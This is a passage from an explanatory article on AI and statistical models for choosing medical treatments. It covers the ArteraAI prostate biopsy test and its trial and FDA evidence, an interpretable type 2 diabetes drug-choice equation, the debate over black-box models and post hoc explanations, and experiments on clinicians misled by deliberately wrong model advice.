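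If 1,000 men like those in the trial all had hormone therapy, it would prevent about 39 metastases over 15 years. If only the 340 model-positive men had it, it would prevent about 36, and the other 660 would avoid the side effects. Avoiding those side effects may be worth three extra metastases. But the estimate of three is uncertain, because the confidence interval for those 660 men runs from 18 metastases caused by hormone therapy to 24 prevented by it.

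A new trial could narrow this range by randomly assigning model-negative men to have hormone therapy or not. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of two percentage points, it would need about 5,100 men and 15 years, which few sponsors would pay for. A man with a negative result might reasonably decline hormone therapy even if he assumed the upper end of the interval was correct, because the treatment would mean four months of side effects for a 1 in 27 chance of avoiding metastasis.

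The test did not clearly identify which men would live longer with hormone therapy. Spratt and colleagues found no significant difference between the test's groups in the therapy's effect on overall survival (interaction p = 0.23) or on survival without metastasis (p = 0.31). They reasonably suggest that an effect on cancer deaths would be hard to see because the patients had a median age of 71 when they joined the trial and 78% of the deaths were not from prostate cancer.

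As expected, hormone therapy reduced prostate cancer deaths more in model-positive men. Their 15-year rate fell from 12.7% to 2.6%, while the rate in model-negative men fell from 6.5% to 5.3%. But the team counted any death after metastasis as a prostate cancer death, so these figures partly repeat the metastasis result.

### Two analyses of the same trial

A year before the full paper, the team had reported a test on RTOG 9408 in a conference abstract. The figures in Spratt, Sun and colleagues (2022), *An AI-derived digital pathology-based biomarker to predict the benefit of androgen deprivation*, differ from the later ones:

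| | 2022 abstract | 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Men whose outcomes trained the model | 3,935, from four trials | 2,024, from two trials |
| Men in the test | 1,719 | 1,594 |
| Median follow-up | 17.6 years | 14.9 years |
| Share of men who were model-positive | 39% | 34% |
| Reduction in 15-year metastasis, model-positive | 9.4 points | 10.5 points |
| Reduction in 15-year metastasis, model-negative | 0.3 points | 0.5 points |
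| Interaction test | p = 0.0021 | p = 0.01 |

The conclusions are the same and the estimated benefits are close, which is mildly reassuring. But by 2023 the team had already seen the results of one analysis of RTOG 9408, so the trial was no longer a completely fresh test. The published result is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than a first analysis of a new trial would have been.

The 2022 and 2023 results are easy to mix up. *Registry launches to assess real-world clinical utility of ArteraAI Prostate Test* (Clarke, 2026), for example, combines the group sizes from 2022 with the hazard ratios from 2023.

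### What the model sees

Spratt and colleagues report that features of the tissue contributed more than 86% of the model's prediction. This figure combines the Gleason score with the features the network learned from the images, so it does not show how much the images add to the pathologist's grade. By including the Gleason score, the model also still uses a human-defined category, although the team wanted to go beyond such categories.

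Model-positive and model-negative men had similar tumour stages, risk groups and levels of PSA, a blood protein that doctors use to detect and monitor prostate cancer. The only notable difference was that 24% of the positive men had a Gleason score of 7, compared with 30% of the negative men. A doctor therefore could not use a patient's file to predict the test result or to recognise a wrong one.

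The Institute of Cancer Research, a British centre involved in a later study of Artera's technology, says the software picks out features "invisible to the human eye". That may be true, or pathologists may be able to see the features but have never had a reason to look for them. Researchers could investigate by showing pathologists the patches that raise a patient's score the most and asking what the patches have in common. If the pathologists identified a certain arrangement of cells, biologists could study whether tumours with it depend more heavily on testosterone.

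Doctors know much more about how hormone therapy works than about how lithium works. But they lack a mechanistic explanation of why hormone therapy should work better in model-positive tumours than in others, and an explanation of the model's results detailed enough to check against a slide. The percentage that the team gives for tissue features describes the model as a whole, so it doesn't help a doctor understand why one man with an ordinary-looking, low-grade tumour has tested positive.

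### Is one trial enough?

Models that choose treatments or predict their results often fail on new patients. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, using data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. Their models accurately predicted which patients would improve in the trial they were trained on, but did no better than chance in the other trials. Training on several trials combined did not improve predictions for the trial left out.

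The trials all tested similar drugs for the same illness. Every model would have looked useful if the researchers had tested it only on held-out patients from its own trial. Predicting a treatment effect should be even harder, and Chen and colleagues' 17 methods for predicting who benefits from aspirin failed in much the same way.

Artera's model passed a test on data from RTOG 9408, a trial that supplied none of its training data. The schizophrenia models failed this kind of test. Its task may also have been easier, because a biopsy slide and a metastasis are physical things, whereas psychiatrists judge improvement in schizophrenia by interviewing patients, which different clinics may do differently. The psychiatric results therefore don't justify dismissing the prostate test, though they are a good reason to want a second trial.

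A second trial could eliminate most of the models that passed the first by luck, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose researchers build 1,000 models to predict who benefits from various treatments, and 100 of them work. Each trial detects 80% of the models that work, and 5% of the worthless ones pass by luck. After one trial, 80 working models and 45 worthless ones have passed, so more than a third of the successes are false. If those 125 models are tested again, 64 working models and about 2 worthless ones pass. The Artera model's p-value of 0.01 is stronger evidence than a bare pass at 0.05, so its chances are better than this example implies, but nobody knows what share of such models work.

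RTOG 9408 also resembled the training trials in ways that a new hospital might not. The same organisation ran all of them, its tissue bank stored the slides, and the team scanned the slides on one type of scanner. But the organisation recruits patients at more than 500 centres, including community and veterans' hospitals. About a fifth of the men in the test were Black, a higher share than among American men diagnosed with localised prostate cancer. The study was still too small to show how well the model works for Black men.

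Medicine has also changed since RTOG 9408. The trial's doctors had almost no access to modern molecular scans, which can reveal small metastases that older scans miss. Some of the men may have had metastases when they joined. Doctors today would find these and treat the men differently. Spratt and colleagues argue that such changes would have affected both arms equally. That would keep the comparison within the trial fair, but a patient diagnosed today may not benefit as much.

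### Authorised for risk, sold for choosing treatment

Artera offers two products with nearly the same name. The FDA (2025), the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, authorised one of them, ArteraAI Prostate, on 31 July 2025. The authorisation covers estimates of a man's risk of metastasis and of death from prostate cancer within ten years, but not predictions of who benefits from hormone therapy.

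Artera sells that prediction in the ArteraAI Prostate Test. This is a laboratory-developed test, which a laboratory designs and runs itself, and it can be sold without the same FDA authorisation. Artera specifies in its announcement that the authorisation applies to the device software.

| | ArteraAI Prostate | ArteraAI Prostate Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information used | Biopsy images | Biopsy images and clinical data |
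| Result | Ten-year risks | Long-term risks and predicted benefit from treatment |
| American status | Authorised by the FDA in 2025 | Laboratory-developed test |

Clarke's article mentions the FDA authorisation under the heading "About the ArteraAI Prostate Test" and then describes how the test predicts benefit from therapy. A doctor could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the FDA had reviewed the hormone therapy claim.

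The FDA authorised the device on ordinary prognostic evidence. According to the agency's summary of its decision, the device sorted 886 patients from three American sites into risk categories. Metastases developed within ten years in 28.1% of the high-risk group and 3.3% of the low-risk group, compared with 8.1% overall.

The same summary includes a warning that African American men whom the device rated as low risk had a 9.0% risk of metastasis, compared with 2.9% for other men with the same rating. The 9.0% risk was higher than the average for everyone in the study. Only 72 African American men took part, so the figure is imprecise, and the FDA advises doctors to take this into account.

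The FDA also set conditions for this new type of device. The label must describe the inputs, the outputs and the situations in which the software may fail, and the developer must test the software on data not used to build it. The conditions do not require the developer to explain which tissue features raise a patient's risk. The FDA's warnings focus on practical safeguards, such as checking the quality of each image and making sure that it belongs to the right patient. These checks are especially important because a doctor would probably not notice from the result that someone had mixed up two men's slides.

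Artera's *NCCN Favorable Intermediate Risk Example Test Report* (2026) states that a patient who tests negative "will likely not benefit" from adding short-term hormone therapy to radiation. It adds that 575 of the 851 patients in a validation study tested negative, "indicating they could avoid treatment". It would be more accurate to tell doctors that the trial found little or no benefit in such men but could not rule out a moderate one.

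### Longer hormone therapy and abiraterone

Men with high-risk prostate cancer often take hormone therapy for two years or more. In *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Digital Pathology Biomarker*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a new model to predict who needs the longer course. They built it with data from six trials and tested it on 1,192 men from a seventh, RTOG 9202, which had randomly assigned men to 4 or 28 months of hormone therapy.

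The longer course reduced the 15-year risk of metastasis by 14 percentage points in the 66% of men who tested positive, so treating about seven of them for the extra two years would prevent one metastasis. In the other men the difference was zero. The evidence that the benefit differed between the two groups (interaction p = 0.04) was weaker than for the short-term model.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that about a third of men with high-risk cancer "could safely be spared" the additional 24 months. The hazard ratio for those men was 1.06, but the interval ran from 0.61 to 1.84. As with the short-term model, the interval includes the average effect in the whole trial, which was again 0.64, so "safely" is too strong. The case for stopping early is better in one respect than the case for skipping the short course, because it spares men two years of side effects rather than four months.

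The two models also drew on overlapping sets of trials. UroToday's *Development and Validation of an AI-Derived Digital Pathology-Based Biomarker* (2023) lists RTOG 9408 among the trials used to train the long-term model, but the short-term model was tested on it. Images from RTOG 9202 helped train the short-term model, and the long-term model was tested on that trial. This is legitimate as long as each model's test data stay out of its training. But only a few large trials have both stored biopsies and long follow-up, and developers use one up whenever they train or test a model on it.

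Abiraterone, a drug that blocks testosterone production more completely, raises a similar choice. Parker, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Prediction of Abiraterone Efficacy in Two STAMPEDE Phase 3 Trials*, studied men with very high-risk cancer that had not spread to distant parts of the body. They used an Artera score that earlier research had validated as prognostic, instead of training a new model to predict benefit. They tested whether the quarter of men with the highest scores gained more from the drug.

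OncoDaily's *STAMPEDE Updates* reports results for 1,137 men who all had long-term hormone therapy. Among the 268 with the highest scores, abiraterone raised the share alive without metastasis after five years from 62% to 81%. Among the other 869, the share rose only from 82% to 84%. Doctors would need to treat about 5 men in the high-scoring group, or 50 in the other, for one more man to be alive without metastasis at five years. The interaction test, which assesses whether the drug's effect differs by score, gave p = 0.02.

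In the abiraterone study, overall survival showed a similar pattern, but time to distant metastasis did not. The short-term hormone therapy model had found a difference in metastasis but none in survival. These results don't contradict each other, because the treatments, patients and lengths of follow-up all differed, but they do mean that the abiraterone study can't count as a repeat of the earlier result.

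To see what drove the score's predictions, the researchers altered the inputs one kind at a time and measured how much the predicted benefit changed. Image features accounted for 77.4% of the score's ability to predict benefit, and clinical risk factors alone did not show who gained more from abiraterone. This suggests that biopsy images contain information about treatment that doctors do not currently use, but the analysis does not identify it.

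The study was a post hoc analysis, meaning the researchers planned it after the trials had begun, though OncoDaily reports that they specified the hypothesis before analysing the outcomes. Artera's *NCCN High/Very High Risk Example Test Report* (April 2026) cited a difference in abiraterone's effect above the score's cutoff two months before the full paper appeared.

### Guidelines and new evidence in 2026

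The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres, added the Artera test to its prostate cancer guideline in 2024 as an optional tool. The network's guidelines influence what American doctors prescribe and what insurers pay for. Daniel Spratt, who led the 2023 study, is the first author of a later version of the guideline.

Noro, Utsumi and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. In *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer*, they reviewed the long-term hormone therapy model and a related prognostic one, and judged them promising but not fully ready for use. They point out that studies of stored trial samples may not reflect how ordinary hospitals prepare and scan tissue. They say routine use should wait for tests on new patients in varied settings and for information on how such models fail, which is particularly hard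 to supply for a black box.

Decipher, a rival test, measures the activity of genes in a tumour. *Decipher prostate test predicts benefit from adding hormone therapy to radiation* (The Cancer Letter, 2026) reports that the test predicted who gained more from short-term hormone therapy in another randomised trial, RTOG 0815. That trial compared higher-dose radiotherapy with and without short-term hormone therapy in men with intermediate-risk cancer (NRG Oncology, 2026).

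This makes it more plausible that some tumours respond better than others, but it doesn't validate Artera's model, which uses different information and might select different men. If the two tests gave opposite recommendations about hormone therapy, a man's doctor would have no good way to choose between them. Running Artera's short-term model on biopsies from RTOG 0815 would show how often the tests disagree, and would also check the model against a second randomised trial, under more modern conditions.

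Artera has also started to collect evidence from everyday practice. Clarke reports that its DIRECT-AI registry enrolled its first patient in August 2026. The registry will follow men who receive the test as part of normal care. Doctors will complete a survey within 14 days of each result, and researchers will record a year later which treatment the patient had. The registry can show whether doctors change their plans because of the test and whether they feel more confident. It has no randomised comparison group, and one year is too short to see most of the metastases that hormone therapy is meant to prevent.

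## Type 2 diabetes: a drug-choice model whose rule can be read

Dennis, Young and colleagues have built an interpretable model for type 2 diabetes, meaning that a person can read and apply its rule, which a doctor can't do with Artera's prostate test. The model is an equation that predicts how well each of five kinds of drug will control a patient's blood glucose. The researchers built it from English general practice records and tested it on data from three randomised trials (*A five-drug class model using routinely available clinical features to optimise prescribing*, 2025).

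People with type 2 diabetes have too much glucose in their blood, which gradually damages the eyes, kidneys and blood vessels. Most take metformin first and later need another drug. Guidelines usually allow several, with little advice on which will lower a particular patient's glucose the most. Doctors track glucose with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects the average level over the past two or three months.

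| Drug class | How it lowers glucose | Share of the prescriptions used to build the model | Share of all prescriptions for which the model ranks it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLP-1 receptor agonists | Imitate a gut hormone that prompts the release of insulin | 4% | 33% |
| SGLT2 inhibitors | Make the kidneys pass glucose into the urine | 13% | 29% |
| Sulfonylureas | Make the pancreas release more insulin | 35% | 28% |
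| Thiazolidinediones | Make the body more sensitive to insulin | 8% | 10% |
| DPP-4 inhibitors | Slow the breakdown of the body's own gut hormones | 39% | Under 0.01% |

Following the model would change most prescriptions. Only 15% of the 212,166 in the records were for the class it ranked first.

### How the equation compares drugs

The model chooses between drugs using nine facts that diabetes clinics routinely record: age, sex, years since diagnosis, HbA1c, body mass index (BMI), kidney function, total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol and ALT, a liver enzyme. In simplified form, it predicts a patient's HbA1c after a year on drug d like this:

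HbA1c on drug d = a(d) + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ, d) + Σ gₖ(zₖ)

Here a(d) is a starting value for each drug. Each fⱼ is a curve for one of the nine inputs, and its shape can differ from drug to drug. The gₖ terms cover facts such as smoking, ethnicity and the number of other diabetes drugs a patient has taken. These are prognostic, and they add the same amount whichever drug the patient takes. They therefore disappear when a doctor subtracts the prediction for drug B from the prediction for drug A:

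Difference = a(A) − a(B) + Σ [fⱼ(xⱼ, A) − fⱼ(xⱼ, B)]

This difference estimates the treatment effect τ(x). Anyone who reads the equation can see that smoking does not affect which drug it recommends.

The equation has 165 coefficients, too many for anyone to apply in their head. Each of the five drugs has one coefficient for sex and four for the curve of each of the other eight inputs. But the terms are added together, as in the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built, so a doctor can look at one curve at a time.

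### One patient's result

Mori, Herder and colleagues (2026), two of whom helped to build the model, apply it to an example patient in *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine*. Her diabetes began when she was 58, and she has an HbA1c of 65 millimoles per mole and a BMI of 30. A doctor enters these and the other inputs, and the model makes five predictions, one for each drug class.

The model predicts the largest falls in HbA1c with a GLP-1 agonist, an SGLT2 inhibitor or a thiazolidinedione. The predicted fall is slightly larger with the GLP-1 agonist, but the confidence intervals overlap. Mori and colleagues suggest that the patient's preferences could decide the choice, for example if she would rather take a tablet than an injection.

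A doctor can trace part of this ranking. The patient is a woman, which counts in favour of GLP-1 agonists. The model ranks them first for 72% of women's prescriptions and 9% of men's. Her sex also favours a thiazolidinedione over a sulfonylurea. To work out exactly how much each input contributes, the doctor would need the full equation, which the team published in an appendix.

If her BMI were 30.5, the model would recommend the same drugs, because its curves are smooth, with no sharp cutoff like the one in Artera's test.

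### Testing the predictions

The records have the usual problem of confounding by indication. HbA1c fell by 12.4 points on average in patients who started a sulfonylurea and by 11.2 in those who started a GLP-1 agonist, which makes the sulfonylurea look better. But 79% of the sulfonylurea patients had previously taken only one class of diabetes drug, compared with 12% of the GLP-1 patients, who were also much heavier. The model adjusts for these differences, but it can't adjust for things missing from the records, such as whether patients took their tablets.

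To test the model, Dennis and colleagues found patients who happened to receive the drug it ranked first and matched each with a similar patient who received a different drug. In regions that supplied no training data, HbA1c was 5.3 points lower in the first group (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 5.7), exactly as the model predicted. In later records it was 5.0 points lower, while the model predicted 5.2. The team considers a difference of 3 points clinically meaningful.

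Some of that benefit has little to do with matching drugs to individual patients. DPP-4 inhibitors were the most common prescription in the training data, yet the model ranked them first only 12 times, so a doctor who stopped prescribing them might achieve part of the gain. The team therefore took each pair of drugs, sorted patients into tenths by the predicted difference between the two, and compared the drugs' observed results within each tenth. The observed differences rose and fell with the predictions, which is much better evidence that the model can distinguish between patients.

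The most informative trial was TriMaster, in which each participant took three of the drugs in turn. This let researchers compare the same person's results on different drugs, which they normally can't do. The model predicted an average benefit of 2.3 points from taking the better drug of each pair, and the trial showed 1.9 (1.4 to 2.4). Participants started with lower HbA1c than patients in the records, which left less room for improvement.

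Trial participants had done better on every drug than the model predicted, so the team adjusted its average predictions to fit the trials before making these comparisons. The trials therefore test the model's predictions of how drug effects vary between patients more strongly than its predictions of which drug works best on average.

None of the three trials included a GLP-1 agonist, the class that the model recommends most often. The group had the same problem with its earlier two-drug model. *Phenotype-based targeted treatment of SGLT2 inhibitors and GLP-1 receptor agonists*, which describes that model, reports that few trials have compared the two classes directly and that none had data available to share. The five-drug model leaves out semaglutide and tirzepatide, two newer and highly potent drugs, because the records had too few patients on semaglutide and none on tirzepatide.

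Over five years, HbA1c reached 69 or more in 35% of patients who took the model's first choice and 46% of matched patients who didn't. Those who took the first choice had 29% less serious kidney decline and 15% fewer heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events, but death rates were similar in the two groups. The researchers attribute the lower kidney and cardiovascular risk mainly to SGLT2 inhibitors and GLP-1 agonists, which help the heart and kidneys regardless of their effect on glucose. Giving everyone one of those drugs might therefore protect patients just as well as following the model.

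### What physiology explains

Physiology explains some of the curves well. SGLT2 inhibitors have a greater advantage in patients with high HbA1c and good kidney function. These drugs send glucose into the urine, so they should remove more of it when the blood contains more and the kidneys filter well.

Other explanations are more tentative. Thiazolidinediones act on fat cells under the skin, and women and heavier people have more of these cells, which probably explains why the drugs do better than sulfonylureas in both groups. GLP-1 agonists might work better in women because the same dose produces higher concentrations in their blood. Dennis and colleagues offer no mechanism for the weaker effect of DPP-4 inhibitors in heavier people, and their discussion doesn't explain why cholesterol or ALT should help choose a drug.

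So a doctor can have a complete explanation of a model's prediction, including how much a patient's cholesterol changed it, without an explanation of the biological mechanism. Mori and colleagues acknowledge that such models give no insight into the underlying disease.

In a rival approach that starts closer to the biology, Ahlqvist and colleagues divided type 2 diabetes into four subtypes in 2018, using measurements that include insulin resistance and insulin production. The subtypes offered more insight into the disease than a model that used the individual measurements, but they were a poorer guide to treatment. Mori and colleagues describe a reanalysis of trial data in which the subtypes explained 20% of the variation in patients' response to sulfonylureas, while the model explained 33%. In a second trial, choosing drugs with the model gave an extra HbA1c reduction of 3.9 points, compared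 with 1.8 for choosing by subtype.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use interpretable models for important decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Rudin also argues that this need not reduce accuracy, contrary to what many researchers assume, at least when the data consist of meaningful measurements such as blood results. On a project to predict electrical failures in New York, different algorithms varied in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading the results, finding faults in the data and trying again. The readable pneumonia model is consistent with Rudin's argument, since it lost no accuracy.

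Readable models also make it easier to allow for facts the model leaves out. Rudin's counterexample is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. It doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A doctor who looks at the diabetes equation can see that heart disease isn't in it. Guidelines recommend SGLT2 inhibitors or GLP-1 agonists for patients with heart disease, so the doctor can put that advice ahead of the model's ranking.

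The argument is weaker for images and genetic data, where individual inputs mean little on their own. In the abiraterone study, for instance, clinical risk factors could not replace biopsy images. Rudin replies that developers can make image models partly readable without losing accuracy, and has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box.

For treatment models, this dispute is hard to settle without randomised data, and Dennis and colleagues don't compare their equation with a black box.

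### Explanations added afterwards

Developers who want to keep a black box can add a post hoc explanation. One popular method, SHAP, divides a prediction into contributions from each input. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, describe a patient with a 15% risk where the average is 10%. SHAP might add two percentage points for age and four for blood pressure, and subtract one for the patient's medication. They warn that these figures describe associations the model has learned, not causes, and can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary. In treatment choice, those are the patients for whom two drugs look about equally good.

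Rudin objects that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one patient in ten, and the doctor can't tell which one. Rudin concludes that doctors then can't trust the black box either. That goes too far, because a trial could show that a model works even if every explanation of it were poor.

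Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that these explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding". A tiny change in an image can produce a very different explanation, and a simple explanation can make doctors overconfident. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam also doubt, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), that current methods can support decisions about individual patients. Ghassemi does consider them useful for auditing systems for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*.

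Babic and colleagues share Rudin's distrust of post hoc explanations, but they would let doctors use black boxes that have done well in clinical trials, much as doctors prescribe approved drugs without knowing the details of the evidence. They make an exception for rationing. If a model decided who got a scarce dialysis machine, they would want a readable rule, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because patients are entitled to know how the hospital chose.

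Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, think the critics ask too much. Human experts' explanations often don't match how the experts reached their judgements either, and scientists learn from simplified models that are strictly false. They judge an explanation by whether it helps people use the system. They cite one experiment in which explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change with its inputs, and another in which radiologists found lung lesions more accurately when the program highlighted parts of the X-ray.

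This is a good answer to the claim that an approximate explanation is worthless. But the X-ray result concerns a diagnosis, which a radiologist can check by looking for a lesion in the highlighted area. If a program highlights part of a prostate biopsy as the reason for recommending hormone therapy, a pathologist can't tell from that area whether the therapy will work.

### A separate rule for each patient

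Khadem Charvadeh, Panageas and Chen (2026), in *Locally Interpretable Individualized Treatment Rules for Black-Box Decision Models*, designed a post hoc method specifically for treatment choice. It fits a simple rule to the black box's behaviour around one patient at a time:

1. A neural network learns to predict outcomes from patients' characteristics and treatments.
2. A second network invents a large number of patients who resemble the real one. It learns which characteristics go together, so that the invented patients are realistic. LIME, an older method, changes each characteristic separately and can produce implausible combinations.
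3. The computer assigns each invented patient one of two treatments at random, and the first network predicts the outcome.
4. The method fits several simple equations to these predictions and selects the one that suits the real patient.

Each equation has this form:

Predicted outcome = baseline + T × (c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …)

T is 1 for one treatment and 0 for the other, so the part in brackets is the predicted difference between them. A doctor can read the coefficients to see which characteristics favor each treatment.

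In simulations, the rules picked the better treatment more than 99% of the time, compared with about 88% for LIME. But the researchers built the main simulation from four regions, each with its own simple equation, which is the structure the method is designed to find. The method still did well when they added a curve that its equations couldn't reproduce.

They then applied it to 1,819 women with breast cancer who had taken either tamoxifen or an aromatase inhibitor, another type of hormone treatment. The aim was to choose the drug that would raise AST, a liver enzyme, the least. Three-quarters of the women had taken an aromatase inhibitor, but the rules recommended tamoxifen for 94% of the 454 women in the test.

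The estimated advantage over giving everyone tamoxifen was 0.19 units of AST per patient. The two policies differ for only 28 women, and 0.19 units across 454 patients totals about 86 units. One woman's AST in the full data rose by 258 units and another's fell by 731, so a single unusual patient could account for the whole difference.

The neural network explained 91% of the variation in AST changes, whereas the diabetes equation explained only 28% of the variation in HbA1c, but this doesn't make the network a better guide to treatment. A woman with very high AST before treatment may improve on either drug, so predicting her improvement doesn't show which drug is better for her. Randomised trials do support many of the differences between drugs that the diabetes equation predicts.

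The local rules matched the network closely. For one woman, bilirubin and creatinine, two ordinary blood measurements, had large effects on the comparison between the drugs. For another, race and marital status mattered more, and creatinine had the opposite effect. Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues present this as evidence that patients need individual rules. It could equally mean that the network has learned accidental patterns, since it is hard to see why being married would change what tamoxifen does to the liver.

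The method can't distinguish these possibilities because it fits its equations to the network's predictions, not to what happened to patients. If confounding has made those predictions wrong, an accurate local rule will reproduce the error. Still, a developer who saw marital status near the top of the list would have good reason to investigate, the kind of auditing Ghassemi recommends.

Because each patient has a separate rule, doctors also can't apply what they learn from one patient to the next. With the diabetes equation, they can learn once that good kidney function favours SGLT2 inhibitors, and notice if a later recommendation seems to contradict that.

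### When doctors ignore the better model

London, who defended tested black boxes by comparing them to lithium, called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" because less accurate models may lead to more deaths. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply that a preference for accurate black boxes may also be a lethal prejudice. Patients benefit only if doctors act sensibly on a model's advice, and Hatherley and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to reject good advice from an algorithm when they find it opaque.

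Suppose a black box would prevent 10 deaths if doctors always followed it, and a readable model would prevent 8. If doctors follow the black box half the time and the readable model three-quarters of the time, the black box prevents 5 deaths and the readable model prevents 6. With slightly different figures, the black box would prevent more. Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque models could bring large benefits, but they object to assuming that the more accurate model will always help patients more.

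London's own standard partly addresses this objection, because a trial that compares patients' outcomes with and without a model also captures the effect of doctors ignoring it. Mori and colleagues propose such a trial for diabetes, with some healthcare providers using the treatment algorithm and others not. Dennis and colleagues agree that a trial would strengthen the case for their model, but note that hospitals and clinics have rarely waited for one before adopting a prediction model.

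## Experiments in which clinicians received wrong treatment advice

Hospitals usually rely on doctors to keep a bad model from harming patients, since doctors make the final decision and can overrule its advice. Several teams have tested this safeguard by giving clinicians wrong advice on purpose.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review. It can lead doctors to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls these errors of commission and omission.

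The 2026 review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The radiologists could have checked each suggestion against the image, whereas a doctor who receives a treatment recommendation often has little to check it against except how patients fare afterwards.

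### A false label that seemed to confirm itself

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors can learn from patients' outcomes that an AI is wrong. They asked 105 doctors, with an average of 13 years' experience, to imagine treating an invented illness with a drug still under development. Each doctor saw 60 invented patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them "highly sensitive" to the drug and 30 "lowly sensitive". The doctor chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

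In fact, the drug worked equally well in both groups, where 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it. In a second experiment, with 118 other doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated how effective the drug was in each group, from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct answer.

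| | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Experiment 1, "lowly sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Experiment 2, "lowly sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors followed the false labels and still believed them after 60 patients. Their own choices help to explain why. The next table applies the true recovery rates to 100 patients in each group, treated as often as the doctors treated them:

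| | Given the drug | Recovered after taking it | Recovered without it | All recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "highly sensitive" | 89 | 63 | 2 | 65 |
| Experiment 1, "lowly sensitive" | 56 | 39 | 9 | 48 |
| Experiment 2, "highly sensitive" | 78 | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Experiment 2, "lowly sensitive" | 37 | 26 | 44 | 70 |

In the first experiment, "highly sensitive" patients recovered more often, as the label predicted, but only because doctors gave them the drug more often. If the doctors had treated both groups equally often, another 17 of every 100 "lowly sensitive" patients would have recovered.

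In the second experiment, equal numbers of patients recovered in both groups. But about twice as many patients in the "highly sensitive" group took the drug and recovered, which could mislead a doctor who remembered mainly those patients. To discover that the drug was useless, the doctor had to notice that untreated patients recovered just as often as treated ones. Psychologists call the mistaken belief that one thing causes another a causal illusion.

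The average rating for "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70 in both experiments, although the drug worked in only one of them. In both, 70% of treated patients recovered, so the doctors may have largely ignored the untreated ones. They also had few untreated patients to look at; in the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. This is another case of the overlap problem, in which doctors who act on a label leave too few patients untreated to check it.

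An earlier experiment supports this account. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, gave a similar task to 99 members of the public and randomly assigned them a small or large budget for the drug. People with small budgets gave it to fewer of the supposedly insensitive patients and rated it as less effective in them. Because the budgets were random, this is fairly good evidence that treating fewer patients makes a drug seem less effective. The label also had its own effect, since people with large budgets treated both groups at similar rates but still thought the drug worked better in the "sensitive" patients.

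The labels in the 2025 experiment did not come from an AI, so doctors might be just as easily misled by a guideline or a colleague. The 2026 experiments had no comparison group to test this. In the first, doctors who liked AI or thought this one was reliable were no more likely to follow its labels than other doctors.

Some of the doctors' behaviour was reasonable, because they knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them whether anyone had tested the AI. Some may also have thought the rating scale meant the share of treated patients who recover. But the evidence against the drug in the second experiment was quite strong. The average doctor treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, with the same recovery rate in both groups. This rules out a benefit of more than about 24 percentage points, and the average ratings were much higher.

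### Wrong antidepressants

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists. The clinicians read 17 descriptions of patients with depression and chose an antidepressant for each. Five descriptions came without advice. The other 12 came with recommendations that the clinicians believed were from machine learning models, and four of these were wrong.

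Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had scored each antidepressant for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or poor (0) choice. A wrong recommendation put a poor choice at the top of a list of five drugs and left the other four unchanged. One such recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient whose description mentioned heart disease caused by high blood pressure, so an attentive clinician could have spotted the problem.

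Without advice, the clinicians' choices scored 0.357 on average. Correct advice raised this to 0.384, an increase that could be due to chance, and wrong advice lowered it to 0.299, a statistically significant fall. The clinicians were about equally confident in all three cases and rated the wrong recommendations only slightly less helpful than the correct ones.

Wrong advice therefore lowered scores about twice as much as correct advice raised them, so a model would have to be right about 68% of the time for the gains to offset the losses. The simulated models were right two-thirds of the time, and clinicians averaged 0.356 with advice, almost the same as without it. They would have scored 0.667 if they had always accepted the top recommendation. So although wrong advice misled some clinicians, ignoring correct advice reduced their average score more.

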